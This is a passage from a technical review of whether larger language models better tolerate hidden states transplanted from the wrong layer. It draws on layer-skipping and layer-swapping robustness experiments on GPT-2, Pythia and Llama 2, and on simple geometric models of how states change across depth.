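Without an adapter, the 8B model's descriptions reached 72% of the hit rate of the existing labels, and the 70B model's reached 96%. This is the best sign so far that a larger frozen model can make more use of a direction from the wrong depth, but it is indirect. The two models had different features and labels, and Pepper and colleagues did not also insert the same directions at a suitable layer, so the 70B model may simply be better at describing directions inserted at any layer. It also produced at least one successful conversation for 61.9% of features, compared with 69.1% for the 8B model, though this share fell for the existing labels too.

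### Injection scales and insertion layers

No published comparison shows whether a wider range of scales works in larger models. Pepper and colleagues counted how many of six scales gave an accurate description of each feature, but only in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Their adapters increased the number in both models. They started the adapter's scale at 5 when training on Llama-3.1-8B and at 30 for the 70B model. The larger model may therefore need longer vectors, but these starting values don't show how much the length can vary before the descriptions fail.

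A simple model suggests that smaller changes per layer would not widen the range. Suppose the inserted vector has c times the native length, and n later updates, at right angles to it and to each other, each have r times the native length. The updates turn the vector by

angle = arctan(r√n / c)

Suppose also that a description is correct only if this angle falls between two limits, so that the model processes the vector enough but doesn't overwrite it. Halving r then halves both the smallest and the largest workable c, which shifts the range to shorter vectors but keeps the ratio between its ends the same.

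Karvonen and colleagues moved the insertion one block earlier in three activation oracles, and only the largest, a 70B model, performed clearly worse. One block is 1.25% of the depth of this 80-layer model, compared with 2.8% in Qwen3-8B, so the 70B model should have been the least affected if larger models tolerate the change better. But the three models come from different families, so the cause could be something other than size.

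### Skipping and swapping layers

Experiments that skip or reorder layers measure mismatch without asking the model for a description, so its ability to follow instructions matters less. Skipping one layer is equivalent to a one-layer transplant. Swapping two adjacent layers also gives the lower layer a state from later in the model than it normally receives, as in back-patching.

In an early version of the skipping test, Belrose and colleagues found that the first layer was crucial, but removing any other single layer barely affected the model's predictions.

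In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) removed each layer in turn and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Outside the first and last layers, the altered models kept most of their accuracy, and swapping two layers did less harm than removing one. Changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model, while moving the last layer was catastrophic only in Pythia.

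Lad and colleagues report that models with more layers were more robust. This is partly a result of the test, because removing one layer takes away 8% of the 12 layers in GPT-2 small but only 2% of the 48 in GPT2-XL. The GPT-2 models were also more robust than the Pythia models. Lad and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and encourages redundancy, and because its layers are smaller. GPT2-XL has about 31 million parameters per layer, counting embeddings, while Pythia 1.4B has about 58 million. They acknowledge that their study cannot separate the effects of dropout, architecture and the number of layers.

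In their set of models, Pythia 410M and 1.4B both have 24 layers, and Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B both have 32. Comparing the models within each pair would be useful because differences would reflect the number of parameters rather than depth.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made the comparison that best isolates tolerance. In the 7B, 13B and 70B Llama 2 models, they passed the state from an early layer directly to a late one, skipping a growing block of middle layers. They measured how much of its performance each model retained, which largely removes the larger models' general advantage.

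As the percentage of layers skipped rose, the results for all three models declined in much the same way. Skipping a quarter of the layers means a jump of 8 layers in the 7B model and 20 in the 70B model. The 70B model therefore tolerated skipping more layers than the 7B model, but about the same fraction of its depth.

Skipping layers removes their computation as well as causing a mismatch. In Llama 2 7B, running the middle layers in reverse or random order did less damage than skipping them, even though nearly every layer then received a state from the wrong depth. Missing computation must therefore account for a good part of the loss from skipping. Sun, Pickett and colleagues did not report the reordering tests for the larger Llama models. Those tests would have compared mismatch across sizes more directly.

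In the same experiments on other models of about 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B behaved like Llama 2 7B, while Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in the order of its layers. Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B both have 32 layers, so neither size nor depth explains the difference. It may come from training, since Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on about 300 billion, or from Pythia's blocks, which run attention and the feed-forward network in parallel instead of in sequence.

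These experiments are most informative about the middle of a model, whereas many transplants insert states near the bottom. Sun, Pickett and colleagues compared hidden states by cosine similarity and found a large middle group of layers with similar states and small groups at either end. The beginning group had two layers in Llama 2 7B and three in the 13B model. For Pythia, they state both that the number of beginning layers grows in proportion to depth and that these layers make up a smaller proportion of larger models, so the trend is uncertain. If the group grows with depth, inserting a state after the second block would place it closer to the middle group in a small model than in a large one. That might help explain why the 70B oracle was sensitive to a move of one block, but nobody has tested it.

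### What could make larger models more tolerant

Smaller changes per layer are the best-supported explanation, but they help only with moves of a fixed number of layers. In the idealised model of Gahtan and colleagues, the cosine similarity between the states at an earlier layer i and a later layer j is √(i/j). Moving a state from layer 16 to layer 15, halfway up a 32-layer model, therefore creates an angle of about 14 degrees, compared with about 9 degrees for a move from layer 40 to layer 39 in an 80-layer model. But moving from layer 16 to layer 2 in the smaller model creates the same 69-degree angle as moving from layer 40 to layer 5 in the larger one, because the target layer is one-eighth as deep as the source layer in both cases.

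Several measurements fit this pattern. Lawson and colleagues found that neighbouring layers were more alike in larger models, and Lad and colleagues found that deeper models were more robust to changes in a single layer. Performance declined similarly across the Llama 2 models when the same percentage of layers was skipped. Csordás and colleagues found that layers at the same relative depth matched best between two Qwen models, which suggests that a deeper model spreads similar processing over more layers. This spreading does little to help a transplant from the upper half of a model to its first few layers, which crosses most of the depth at any model size.

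Having more layers after the insertion may not help to correct the state. If later updates are at right angles to the inserted state and make it five times as long, the final state has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the inserted one, whether the growth takes 30 layers or 75. Each layer of the deeper model then contributes less, which cancels the advantage of having more layers.

Real layers can do better than this if they respond to the error. Lad and colleagues point to earlier work on self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for a part that researchers have removed. They suggest that residual connections let a model form many short computational paths, so no single path is essential. More layers could provide more such paths.

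The results for Llama 2 suggest that any benefit from extra layers is modest. When the middle half of the layers is skipped, the 7B model has 8 layers left after the gap and the 70B model has 20, yet both models retained about the same share of their performance. This is not conclusive for transplants, because skipping moves states to later layers, where they tend to be too short. A late state inserted into an early layer tends to be too long, and might benefit more from extra layers.

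Better instruction following explains most of the gap between the Llama 2 models in the TextWorld test, but it is not the same as tolerance for states from the wrong layer. A larger model that follows the inspection prompt more reliably will give more usable answers even if the wrong layer degrades them just as much. Instruction following can't easily explain the improvement in Qwen, because each adapter had already been trained to produce descriptions in the right form.
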